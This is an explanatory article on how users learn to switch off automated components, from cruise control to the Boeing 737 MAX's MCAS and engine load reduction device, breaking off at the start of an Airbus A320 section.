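# Training and information for users on switching off the automated parts of AI-enabled products

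## What switching off an automated component involves

An automated component is a part of a product that senses, decides or acts without a command from the user at that moment. For example, an airliner's computers can move its control surfaces, an insulin pump can change a dose, a trading program can place orders, and an AI assistant can send a message. Users usually want these components to work, but occasionally one malfunctions, or does what its designers intended in a situation they did not foresee, and someone has to stop it. Whether that person succeeds depends partly on the product's design and partly on whether they have learned that the component exists, how to stop it, and how to carry on without it. Manufacturers, employers and regulators provide this knowledge in forms ranging from a line in a manual to a session in a flight simulator.

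### Disabling, override, emergency stop and fallback

People use "switching off" to mean several different actions. Cruise control, which holds a car at a speed the driver has chosen, is simple enough to show the differences between them.

Disabling an automated component means switching it off so that it stays off until someone switches it on again. In the 2025 Nissan Juke, one push of the main switch turns off cruise control, removes its symbol and the set speed from the display, and erases the stored speed. An override is a user's action that temporarily takes precedence over the automation without switching it off. For example, a driver overrides cruise control by pressing the accelerator to pass a lorry. According to Hyundai's *Driving your vehicle*, the car returns to its earlier speed when the driver releases the pedal.

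Braking makes the car stop holding its speed, but according to Kia's *Cancelling Cruise Control*, neither the brake pedal nor the CANCEL button turns the system off, and one movement of the resume switch brings the old speed back. Cruise control therefore has at least three modes: working, standing by and off. A mode is a state of the system in which a given control or event has a particular effect. Mazda's *When Driving* describes an OFF/CANCEL switch that turns cruise control off with a single press if the driver has not set a speed, and with a long press or two presses if the driver has.

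An emergency stop halts the whole machine, whatever it was doing. A car has no exact equivalent, but the engine switch comes closest. Toyota's *Emergency, in case of* gives the steps for a car that will not stop normally. The driver presses the brake firmly with both feet, without pumping it, and shifts to neutral. If the lever will not move, the driver holds the engine switch for at least two seconds or presses it three or more times in succession. The steering then loses its power assistance. According to Honda's *Emergency Engine Stop*, the brakes lose theirs too, so steering and slowing the car take more effort and time. The driver does not have to work out which component is at fault, but loses working functions along with the faulty one.

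Some drivers had to consider that trade-off in May 2018, when Fiat Chrysler recalled about 4.8 million vehicles because their cruise control might not disengage. *Owners of Certain Fiat Chrysler Automobiles Should Stop Using Cruise Control*, a notice from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, advised drivers to stop the car with the brake if this happened, shifting to neutral first if necessary, and then to put it in park. UPI (2018) reported that the fault would end only when the driver stopped the car and shifted into park.

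The fallback is the way the user does the task once the automation is off. For cruise control it is the driver's own foot, which makes the example an easy one. For other products it may be a skill that the user has not practised for years. CSIRO's *AI Mode Switcher*, a design guide from Australia's national science agency, carries the same distinctions over to AI products. It recommends a switch that deactivates the AI component, and treats this as separate from overriding a single decision, such as skipping a route that a navigation system proposes. CSIRO also names a cost: with the AI off, performance depends on the quality of whatever remains. (CSIRO uses "fallback" for something else, the undoing of a decision after the system has executed it.)

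### The steps a user must complete

To switch off a component that is acting wrongly, a user has to notice the problem, identify the component causing it, know that it can be switched off, find and use the control, confirm that the component is off, and do the task another way. The attempt can fail at any of these steps, and the steps require different kinds of preparation.

Noticing a problem takes attention and a sense of what normal behaviour looks like. Stephen Casner of NASA and Edwin Hutchins of the University of California San Diego compared airline pilots with drivers of partially automated cars in *What Do We Tell the Drivers?* (2019). They report that vigilance falls off within about 15 to 20 minutes and that people overestimate their ability to notice anything out of the ordinary. In one survey they cite, 40% of respondents said their vehicle had startled them or behaved unexpectedly.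 A driver who has never felt the car brake by itself cannot tell whether this is normal behaviour or a fault.

Users may struggle to identify which component is acting because several can produce the same effect. When a car slows unprompted, adaptive cruise control may be keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead, or another component may be braking to avoid a collision. The user needs a list of the components and a display that shows which are active. One survey found that, for some functions, 20% of drivers did not know whether their own car had them. Names can add to the confusion. "Lane keeping" may refer to a system that steers, one that intervenes only when the car leaves its lane, or one that only sounds a warning. Components can also change mode without a command from the driver, with only a subtle sign on the display.

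Users must already know that they can switch the component off, because a person who has never heard of an off switch is unlikely to look for one in an emergency. Casner and Hutchins propose teaching every driver how to activate and deactivate each function, and when the car does so by itself.

The control then has to respond to what the user does with it, and engine buttons are the clearest evidence that it may not. In July 2007 a Toyota Camry accelerated out of control in California and hit another car, killing the other driver. The Camry's driver told investigators that they had pushed the power button several times. At speed the button worked only if held for three seconds, which the driver did not know. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Theft Protection and Rollaway Prevention* (2011) describes the case and proposes making all such buttons respond to a half-second push,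 whether or not the car is moving. It also describes a crash near San Diego in August 2009 that killed four people in a Lexus with the same three-second delay and no mention of it on the dashboard. The investigator gave excessive speed as the cause, found that a floor mat had apparently trapped the accelerator, and listed the button among other significant factors.

Much of the rest of NHTSA's evidence consists of owners' complaints, which the agency acknowledged were self-reported and mostly not investigated. In one, a driver who had been using cruise control at 55 miles an hour accelerated to overtake, and the car kept accelerating. The driver, apparently not knowing which system was responsible, tried the brakes, the power button, the cruise control lever and neutral, and reported that none of them worked.

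To confirm that a component is off, users need an indicator and must know how to read it. In Honda's *To Switch the Cruise Mode*, the green light turns white when the driver cancels cruise control and goes out when the driver switches it off. On the Juke, Nissan uses grey for cancelled and a blank display for off. A driver who doesn't know what the colours mean may take white or grey for off. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a fuller requirement in its 2007 guide to the actions that power plant staff take by hand after a fire. Staff need indications that show which action is necessary, guide them through it, and verify that it had the expected result.

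The last step is taking over the task. Casner and Hutchins write that pilots and drivers overestimate how well they can do this, and cite a study in which drivers using highway automation moved their feet away from the brake pedal, sometimes underneath it. Information helps little with this step, because the user needs recent practice at doing the task by hand.

### Adding up the time

If the steps follow one another, the time a user needs is their sum:

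T = t(notice) + t(identify) + t(recall the off switch) + t(work the control) + t(confirm) + t(resume the task)

An attempt to switch off the component succeeds only if T is shorter than the time left before harm occurs. An emergency stop removes most of the second term, and good training shortens several others.

Published reaction times usually cover only part of this sum. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves until they ask the driver to take over. One of those articles, an analysis of 520 takeover cases, found an average reaction time of 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 75 metres in 2.72 seconds. These times run from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate movement of the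 wheel or brake. They leave out the time it takes to notice a fault that triggers no alert, and the time the driver then needs to bring the car under control. Some drivers also react much more slowly than average, so a procedure that suits the average driver will leave them without enough time. Results from driving simulators may not carry over to the road. For 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds.

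The NRC handles this uncertainty by distinguishing feasible manual actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a demonstration shows that staff can diagnose the situation and act within the time available. It is reliable only if there is also enough spare time for problems the demonstration leaves out, such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, a failed first attempt, or a colleague who copes badly with pressure. Few consumer products come with an analysis of feasibility or reliability that a buyer could read.

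### Means of teaching

Users usually get their instruction from the owner's manual, which is weak on its own. Casner and Hutchins call it a seldom-used glove box reference, and experience in aviation suggests that making it longer would help little. The Boeing 727-200's operations manual had 342 pages in 1970, the Boeing 757's had about 1,500 in 1983, and the Airbus A320's now has roughly 2,700, more than any pilot could memorise.

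A label has room for only a few words, but it sits beside the control and reaches people who never open the manual. An on-screen message can appear when the user needs it, if the software detects the condition that calls for it. A tutorial leads the user through the steps in advance, but the user can skip it. In a demonstration, another person shows how the product works. In one survey, 52% of drivers said they would like to learn about a new car this way at the dealership, though a study of dealers' instruction found that its quality varied greatly. Only a drill, in a simulator or on the real machine, makes the user perform the steps, and an instructor can add time pressure and surprise.

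Professionals also use checklists, which are written sequences of steps that the user reads out or follows in a given situation. Users must do some steps, called memory items, immediately from memory before opening the list. Checklists reduce how much users have to remember, but users must identify the situation before they can use one.

Carrying out the right instruction while frightened is much harder than recognising it on a page. NASA engineers made this point, in a passage that NHTSA reproduced, about a button that must be held for three seconds. Many owners did not know this rule. But in an emergency, the engineers wrote, people most commonly revert to the "well-learned, oft-practiced, always-successful procedure". Here that is a short push, which fails on this button however often the driver repeats it. A sentence in the manual might have taught owners the rule, but it would probably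 not have displaced a habit they rehearsed every time they parked. Practice can displace that habit, and a design change can accommodate it. The buttons in Toyota's and Honda's emergency instructions also respond to three presses in a row, which is roughly what a panicking driver does.

Simple information still has some value. Casner and Hutchins cite two studies in which brief introductory advice had lasting effects on how people perceived and used automation. But stopping a system within seconds is harder than using it sensibly from day to day. Someone has to watch people try it to find out whether they can, as researchers do when they test checklists and drills on pilots, or as device makers do when they run usability tests of their instructions.

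### Professional and lay users

Professional users work with the system as part of a job and can be required to train and be tested, while lay users have it for private purposes and usually have no required training. Airlines, for example, select their pilots, train them before they carry passengers and test them repeatedly afterwards. Pilots then do much of their learning in the cockpit, beside a more experienced colleague who can notice mistakes. Professionals also have a duty to follow procedures, so an employer can have some confidence that they will act on instructions. The NRC's guide can therefore call for a written procedure for every manual action, training on it for every operator, enough staff on duty, and periodic demonstrations that operators can still perform the action.

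Carmakers cannot require buyers to do any of this. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) reports that most drivers receive little or no training on technologies that partially automate driving. The driver also may not be the buyer. The Lexus in the San Diego crash was on loan. Its driver had served 19 years in the California Highway Patrol, but professional experience with other vehicles does not guarantee that a driver knows how a particular button behaves.

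Casner and Hutchins are optimistic that training would help lay users, based on the airlines' record. By 1996 about half the airline fleet had advanced autopilots, yet the crash rate had not changed in 13 years. It fell around the time that airlines began to teach pilots how automation works and how it affects their own attention. They argue that little else about the cockpit changed in those years, but the timing alone is weak evidence that training caused the fall. They also report that teenagers who took driver education crashed about as often as those who did not. They attribute most of those crashes to aggression and alcohol, which a class does not prevent, and argue that guided instruction might still correct misunderstandings about a machine. That is plausible but needs testing on drivers.

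### When to leave the automation on

Many automated components exist to prevent accidents. Automatic emergency braking, for example, brakes when the driver has failed to. A user who has learned only how to switch it off may do so just before it is needed.

The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is the classic case of operators overriding an automated safety system. On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. The operators believed the valve was shut because of an indicator light, which showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. Emergency cooling came on automatically, but the operators feared that the system was filling up with water and cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The core partly melted, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The President's Commission on the Accident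 at Three Mile Island found that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had left the emergency cooling alone.

The operators were professionals whose training had conditioned them to keep the water level steady. Airlines have had to correct the opposite habit, giving what Casner and Hutchins call "turn-it-off training" to pilots who tended to trust the automation over their own judgement. Whether instructions should encourage or discourage switching a component off depends on which error their readers are likely to make, so they have to set out when to switch it off, when to leave it on, and how to restore it after a mistake. Casner and Hutchins recommend that drivers settle such questions before they get into the car.

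## Boeing 737 MAX: pilots who were not told what they had to switch off

Airline pilots train and take tests throughout their careers, but in 2018 and 2019 two crews flying the Boeing 737 MAX, a model in airline service since May 2017, had to stop an automated system that their manuals left out. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots, and on each flight a faulty sensor activated it. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 on board.

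### What MCAS did

Boeing added MCAS because of the MAX's engines. They were larger than those of the previous model, the 737 Next Generation, and the 737 sits too close to the ground for them to fit in the same position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. According to *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Engine thrust tended to raise the nose further, and a wing at too steep an angle loses its lift, which pilots call a stall. In one test manoeuvre, the control column also went slack where the rules of the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), require smooth resistance. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the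 wings, found that they did not solve the problem, and turned to software.

The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots adjust, or trim, the stabiliser to keep the aircraft's nose at a steady angle without constant pressure on the control column. The column moves the elevator, a smaller surface hinged to the back of the stabiliser. If the stabiliser moves far enough in one direction, the elevator cannot counteract it, however hard the pilots pull.

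The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, took part in both foreign investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes the original logic.

1. MCAS became active only when the pilots were flying by hand, with the autopilot off and the flaps fully retracted. (Flaps are panels that extend from the wings for take-off and landing.)
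2. It took the angle of attack from one of the aircraft's two sensors and compared it with a threshold that depended on speed.
3. If the reading exceeded the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser to lower the nose. In the two accidents the first such movement lasted nine or ten seconds.
4. Once the reading fell below the threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser back.
5. The pilots could stop or reverse the movement at any time with the electric trim switches on their control wheels. If the reading was still high five seconds after they let go, MCAS lowered the nose again.

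With a working sensor, the sequence ends by itself because lowering the nose reduces the angle of attack. With a sensor stuck at a high reading, the sequence could repeat for as long as the flaps stayed up and the pilots flew by hand. The switches on the control wheel could therefore only interrupt it for five seconds at a time.

To disable MCAS, the pilots had to use two other switches, marked STAB TRIM CUTOUT, on the stand between their seats. These disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor from both the automation and the pilots' own trim switches. The pilots then have to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

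### A procedure for the symptom

Boeing wrote no separate procedure for an MCAS failure because it expected pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure, which they already knew. This procedure is for a stabiliser that moves when it should not, whatever the cause. The pilots hold the control column firmly, disengage the autopilot and the autothrottle (which sets engine power) if these are on, set the switches to CUTOUT, and trim by hand. A crew can follow the procedure without knowing which component is at fault, but they still have to recognise a runaway stabiliser.

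Boeing told the NTSB it had assumed that pilots would readily recognise the fault from the turning trim wheel, the change in flight path or the heavier control column, act at once to relieve the force, and follow the procedure from memory. Boeing made the same assumptions for all its models, and FAA guidance allowed them. On this basis, it classed an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two grades below "catastrophic". A "major" classification meant that the activation might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload.

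Boeing also checked the classification with pilots in an engineering simulator, but it simulated only the stabiliser movement that MCAS would cause, not the sensor fault behind it. On the accident flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and made the captain's airspeed and altitude readings disagree with the first officer's. The crews therefore had to interpret several symptoms at once, most of which pointed to other problems.

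Even the stabiliser's movement was ambiguous. Boeing had reasoned that pilots would recognise continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser, but MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed and resumed five seconds later. The 737 also has an older system, speed trim, that moves the stabiliser automatically in ordinary flight. Indonesia's final accident report, quoted by the House committee, found that a crew unaware of MCAS might mistake its activation for speed trim, although MCAS moved the stabiliser faster.

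Pilots had little time to respond to an MCAS activation. A Boeing engineering document from July 2015 put the typical reaction time at about four seconds. It also recorded that in November 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had found the result "catastrophic", because the aircraft gained speed that the pilot could not control. According to the House committee, Boeing updated this document six times between 2015 and 2018 but never gave the information to the FAA, airlines or pilots, since no rule specifically required it to.

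The slow response in the simulator shows that a professional test pilot could take much longer than the assumed time, which would have been fatal in a real flight. One such response is not enough to establish how often airline pilots would be slow, and Boeing changed MCAS considerably after 2012. In the US nuclear regulator's terms for manual actions, Boeing had evidence that the response was feasible and a warning that it was not reliable.

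### How MCAS stayed out of the manual

Pilots who move to a new version of an aircraft they already fly need only "differences training", which the FAA grades from Level A to Level E. At Level A, reading a bulletin can be enough. Level B adds a lecture or computer course with a test, and Level E requires a full flight simulator or the aircraft itself. One of Boeing's main goals for the MAX was to limit training for pilots of the previous model to Level B and 16 hours. In May 2013 the programme's chief project engineer emailed senior colleagues a list of threats to this goal, including a change to the autopilot that MCAS had made necessary.

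Later that month, Boeing employees met to discuss what to call MCAS. One complaint in the company's tracking database was that "every new buzzword" meant costs for Boeing and the airlines because manuals and training had to change. The minutes, dated 7 June, record the worry that emphasising MCAS as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact". The group decided to use the name only inside Boeing and to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to do certification work on its behalf agreed to the plan.

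Boeing had also considered a cockpit light that would come on if MCAS failed to activate. It dropped the idea and relied on the existing speed trim warning. The light would not have revealed a false activation, but every MAX pilot would have learned from it that MCAS existed.

On 30 March 2016 the programme's leaders approved a redesign of MCAS, which the NTSB describes as a revision to improve the aircraft's behaviour in low-speed stalls. Within hours, the House committee found, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the flight crew operations manual, on the ground that it worked only far outside the normal range of flight. The FAA agreed. It was in a poor position to object, because it did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first accident, according to the DOT Office of Inspector General's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes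 Hindered Its Oversight*. (DOT is the US Department of Transportation, to which the FAA belongs.)

Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in October 2019 that the company had wanted to give pilots what they needed to fly the aircraft, without educating them on system details. That principle is reasonable for manuals that already run to thousands of pages, but a system that can lower the nose repeatedly is more than a detail, and the reasons recorded in the 2013 minutes were cost and training. Boeing also pointed out that its employees had often mentioned MCAS by name to the FAA and to airlines, and had called it new. The House committee accepts that Boeing gave the FAA information about MCAS, and writes that it is hard to know whether the omissions were deliberate deception or poor judgement, though the effect on pilots was the same either way. John Hamilton, a senior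 Boeing engineer who testified at the same hearing as Muilenburg, acknowledged that pilots wanted more information and said that the manuals would include it.

### Three crews, one fault

Three MAX crews dealt with a false activation of MCAS, and one landed safely. On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a Lion Air MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the new sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the one on the right. The captain's stick shaker started as the aircraft lifted its nose for take-off and continued for the rest of the flight. Once the flaps were up, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds, and the crew raised it with the trim switches. This happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself.

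The captain then set the cutout switches to CUTOUT. When he put them back to normal, the problem returned almost immediately, so he set them to CUTOUT again. This confirmed to the crew that the fault came through the electric trim, and they turned the trim wheel by hand for the rest of the flight. According to the House committee, an off-duty pilot in the cockpit's spare seat recognised what was happening and told them what to do.

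This crew completed every step without knowing that MCAS existed. After landing, the captain reported the airspeed and altitude warnings and a light for another system, but did not mention that the stabiliser had been moving or that the crew had used the cutout switches.

The next morning a different crew flew the same aircraft as flight 610. The sensor readings differed by the same amount as before, the stick shaker started, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. After the flaps were retracted, MCAS lowered the nose. The crew trimmed it back up, but five seconds later MCAS lowered it again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which disabled MCAS. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS activated more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The crew used the trim switches to counter each movement, but they did not fully reverse the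 last few, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

The pilots noticed and responded to each nose-down movement, but did not recognise the movements as a runaway stabiliser and so did not use the cutout switches. The override may have made the problem harder to recognise, because it worked every time and the movement appeared to stop. A pilot who knew that MCAS acts only with the flaps up would have had a reason to link the two minutes without nose-down movements to the position of the flaps, and to extend the flaps again.

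Before the second accident, airlines received some of the missing information. On 7 November 2018 the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading. The FAA told pilots to use the runaway-stabiliser procedure and to leave the switches in CUTOUT for the rest of the flight. Neither this directive nor a Boeing bulletin issued the day before mentioned MCAS. Boeing named MCAS in a message to airlines on 10 November, after they asked for more detail. In January 2019 Boeing was still arguing to the FAA that its reasons for leaving MCAS out of the training material remained valid.

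On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59 degrees above the right one, and the stick shaker and several alerts followed. With the flaps up, MCAS lowered the nose for nine seconds. The captain began to correct this about 12 seconds after the movement started, which is close to the slow response that Boeing had recorded in 2012, but he reversed only part of it. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again. The captain reversed all of this second movement, but part of the first remained. The two pilots then discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data recorder shows that they used them.

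The pilots had now identified the symptom, remembered the switches and disabled MCAS, as the FAA's directive required. But the stabiliser was still set nose-down, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The fallback was to turn the trim wheel by hand, and it failed. According to Ethiopia's preliminary accident report, the first officer tried it and said that it was not working. The engines were still at take-off power, and the faster an aircraft flies, the harder the air presses on the stabiliser and the harder the wheel is to turn.

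About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim commands from the pilots, which the NTSB interprets as a sign that the switches were no longer in CUTOUT. Restoring power to the electric trim also reactivated MCAS, which lowered the nose for the last time five seconds after the pilots' second command.

If the pilots on this flight had used electric trim to bring the stabiliser back to a normal position before cutting the power, they would have had far less to correct by hand. The FAA's directive mentioned that electric trim could relieve the force beforehand, but it did so in a note and not as a step, and a crew under that much pressure could easily miss it.

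### Pilot skill or design

After the second accident, pilots, journalists and officials argued over how much the crews were to blame. William Langewiesche, a journalist and former professional pilot, made the best-known case against the crews in the *New York Times Magazine* in September 2019. In this view, competent pilots should be able to deal with a stabiliser that moves by itself, whatever the cause. The Lion Air crew of 28 October had the same fault and landed. The Ethiopian crew left the engines at high power while the aircraft gained speed. Lion Air also had a poor safety record, and the European Union banned it from member states' airports from 2007 to 2016.

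The House committee responded to the charge that the crews were novices by citing the pilots' experience. Lion Air 610's captain had more than 5,100 hours on 737s and its first officer more than 4,200. Ethiopian 302's captain had more than 5,500, but its first officer had only 207 and had held a commercial licence for three months. Three of the four pilots were therefore not novices, but hours of ordinary flying are a poor measure of whether someone can handle a runaway stabiliser. The Ethiopian captain had reportedly never trained in the airline's own MAX simulator.

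The NTSB compared what all three crews did with what Boeing had assumed. Their responses differed from one another, and none matched the assumption, including that of the crew who landed safely. No crew carried out the runaway-stabiliser procedure at the first nose-down movement. The NTSB attributes this largely to competing alerts. Each alert can have its own checklist, and the first Lion Air crew went through three: one for unreliable airspeed, one for disagreeing altitudes and one for the runaway stabiliser. The first two were correct responses to real warnings, but neither would have stopped MCAS. Research that the NTSB cites has found that several simultaneous alerts can narrow people's attention and lead them to respond late or in the wrong order. FAA researchers had warned as early as 1996 that secondary alerts could make it hard for pilots to discern the primary failure. (The section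 on the Airbus A320 takes up how crews use checklists when surprised.)

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, including that it require Boeing to reassess its assumptions taking into account every alert that a fault could trigger, develop tested methods for predicting how pilots respond, and set standards for displays that direct pilots to the most urgent action. The recommendations do not imply that the crews performed well; Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, said that they did not analyse the pilots' actions. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House committee, said that an appropriately trained pilot should be able to fly an airliner safely "on his or her worst day" (Shepardson, 2019).

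The evidence that the design was at fault is stronger. Better-practised crews might well have saved both aircraft, but a safety assessment has to hold for ordinary and slow pilots as well as the best, and one of Boeing's own test pilots had failed to meet the standard. The choice between blaming the design and blaming the pilots' lack of practice is also a false one, because practice is part of the design. Boeing had relied on pilots to respond quickly and correctly while working to keep their training short.

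The FAA still has little data to check such assumptions. A later review by the Department of Transportation's inspector general found a lack of quantifiable human-factors data, according to AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*.

### What changed for the return to service

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide in March 2019, and the FAA allowed it to fly again in November 2020. The first changes were to the MCAS software, which now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they disagree by too much. MCAS now lowers the nose only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and only so far that the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the control column alone. A single broken sensor should therefore no longer force the crew to find a switch within seconds.

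The FAA also required eight rewritten checklists, including those for a runaway stabiliser, unreliable airspeed and disagreeing sensors. In the new runaway-stabiliser checklist, the pilots first control the aircraft's pitch and speed and use electric trim to relieve the force on the column. If the runaway continues after they disengage the autopilot, they use the cutout switches. According to the advice on trimming by hand, flying more slowly makes the wheel easier to turn, and both pilots can turn it together. These additions address the difficulties the Ethiopian crew had after disabling MCAS.

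Boeing dropped its opposition to simulator training in January 2020. The *New York Times* reported that pilots from several airlines had flown emergencies in simulators as part of Boeing's work to return the aircraft to service, and that many had relied on their flying skills instead of the correct procedures. These pilots knew they were taking part in a test of the MAX after two widely reported accidents, so crews on an ordinary flight would probably have done no better.

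In September 2020, regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union tested the proposed training at London Gatwick with pilots of varying experience from US and foreign airlines, and concluded that it was adequate. That overall conclusion is less informative than a count of how many crews completed each step, and how quickly. The FAA then required every MAX pilot to practise in a simulator before flying the aircraft. The session covers an activation of MCAS, a runaway stabiliser with trimming by hand, and a false angle-of-attack reading at take-off.

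The FAA's simulator tests during the recertification are open to more serious doubt. They measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Earlier assumptions about this reaction time had proved wrong. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the tests. Reaction times from pilots who know what is coming, or whom the manufacturer has influenced, cannot show how a surprised crew will perform. The redesign is the better safeguard because it makes safety depend less on how quickly pilots react.

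### The load reduction device

The MAX had another automatic component that most of its pilots had never heard of. Its CFM International engines contain a load reduction device. If a bird strike or a broken blade throws the fan off balance, the device separates the fan from the rest of the engine to keep the vibration from causing further damage. Large birds struck engines on Southwest Airlines MAXs near Havana on 5 March 2023 and near New Orleans on 20 December 2023. Each time, the device activated as designed, but oil then leaked onto hot engine parts and burned. The aircraft takes its cabin air from the engines, so smoke filled the cabin on the first flight and the cockpit on the second. Both crews landed safely.

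The maintenance manuals described the device, but the pilots' manuals left it out. According to AviationPros' *After 2 Serious 737 Max Engine Incidents at Southwest, Boeing Alerts Pilots* (2024), Boeing explained the omission by saying that the device does not affect how the aircraft handles, that the crew cannot influence it, and that it changes none of their procedures. Pilots told FlightGlobal that they had only recently learned of the device. In a confidential complaint to the FAA, a Southwest pilot compared the omission to MCAS.

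The comparison holds only in part. MCAS was a flawed design that the pilots had to disable, whereas the load reduction device protects the engine and has no off switch. The pilots must shut off the flow of air from the damaged engine, which requires choosing the right checklist. AviationPros describes three that could seem to apply. The one for engine failure stops the engine but leaves the air flowing. The one for smoke leads the crew through a series of possible electrical sources. Only the checklist for an engine fire or severe damage includes the fire handle, which stops the smoke by cutting off the air.

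Boeing's reasoning was therefore incomplete, because a crew that cannot control a component may still need to know about its side effects, which can determine the correct procedure. In February 2024 Boeing sent airlines a bulletin stating that pilots should treat smoke together with an engine failure as severe engine damage. Later that year it added an explanation of the device to the pilots' manual and updated the checklists in their handbook.

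In June 2025 the NTSB's *Mitigations Concerning Load Reduction Device Activation in CFM International LEAP-1B Engines* included an urgent recommendation that the FAA make sure airlines told their pilots about the New Orleans incident and the new instructions. It also asked Boeing and CFM to finish a software change that would close an air valve automatically after the device activates, and asked regulators to make the change compulsory. Aviation Week's *NTSB Urges Swift Action, More Awareness On CFM Leap Safety System* reported that the NTSB had spoken to several MAX pilots and concluded that some might still not be fully aware of the incidents, more than a year after Boeing's first bulletin. In July the European regulator, EASA, published *Potential Risk Management Issue after Engine Load Reduction Device Activation* (2025), a bulletin for operators of all CFM's LEAP engines, including those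 on some Airbus aircraft, but its recommendations were not mandatory.

FAA staff disagreed about what to do until the software was ready. In October 2024 a safety panel proposed that MAX crews take off with the air supply from the left engine shut off, which would keep smoke out of the cockpit if that engine's device activated. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA overrode the proposal. Other FAA staff had argued that changing the take-off procedure would add to pilots' workload and create new risks. This resembles the choice between training and design that followed the MCAS accidents. Shutting off the air before every take-off removes the need for a fast response in a rare emergency, but it gives crews an extra step to carry out and reverse on every flight.

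The New Orleans crew chose the right checklist. According to the NTSB's *Develop Realistic Scenario-Based Simulated Training for Smoke in the Cockpit Events* (2026), the engine shook violently, and the captain called for the fire and severe damage checklist before any smoke appeared. Smoke then filled the cockpit within about five seconds. The captain could see nothing beyond the first officer and had trouble reading the instruments. When the first officer pulled the fire switch, the smoke began to clear quickly. This crew did not need to know about the device because they recognised severe damage from the shaking. Some pilots worry that the device could hide the severity of the damage by reducing the vibration, though the FAA said it had no evidence of this in either incident.

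The crew's difficulty was in carrying out the steps. Even the captain, a check pilot who tests other pilots, told investigators that talking about stress and surprise in a training room had not been adequate preparation. US rules do not require airline pilots to experience simulated smoke in the cockpit. Instructors who choose to include it only announce that the cockpit is filling with smoke, and the pilots can still see every switch clearly. When NTSB staff tried the procedure in a simulator with FAA, Boeing and pilots' union representatives, they used the kind of clouded-lens masks that firefighters train with. In May 2026 the NTSB recommended realistic smoke training for all crews who carry paying passengers.

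The Department of Transportation's inspector general reached a similar conclusion in *FAA Followed Its Policy When Responding to Fume Events*. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* reports that simulators did not adequately represent the device and did not simulate smoke and fumes. The FAA agreed to act on the findings. The inspector general expected the software change to be complete in 2026 and installed across the fleet by mid-2028, so many MAX crews will have to stop the smoke themselves until then.

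## Airbus A320 family: a published procedure, an improvised one, and how checklists are tested

In late 2014, actions in the cockpit disabled most of the automatic protections on two Airbus A320-family aircraft in flight. On 5 November, the crew of Lufthansa flight 1829 switched off an air data unit to stop a protection that was forcing the nose down, and landed safely. Their remedy became a written emergency procedure within five weeks. On 28 December, the crew of AirAsia flight 8501 was dealing with a recurring minor fault, and one of the pilots probably cut the power to two flight computers. All 162 people on board died. Cutting power to those computers was never an approved step in flight.

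### Normal Law and Alternate Law

A320 pilots steer with a sidestick, a small lever that sends electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The computers respond to the stick according to their mode, which Airbus calls a "law". In Normal Law, the usual mode, they limit the aircraft's bank, pitch and angle of attack whatever the pilot does with the stick. After certain failures they switch to Alternate Law, which drops several of these limits.

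One of the Normal Law limits prevents a stall. With the autopilot off, it becomes active when

α > α_prot(M)

Here α is the measured angle of attack, and α_prot is a threshold that falls as the Mach number M, the aircraft's speed as a fraction of the speed of sound, rises. Once the protection is active, the position of the stick sets a target angle of attack. Releasing the stick sets the target to α_prot, and pulling it fully back sets it to a somewhat larger angle, α_max. The computers then raise or lower the nose until the measured angle matches the target.

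### Lufthansa 1829: 55 minutes to find the switch

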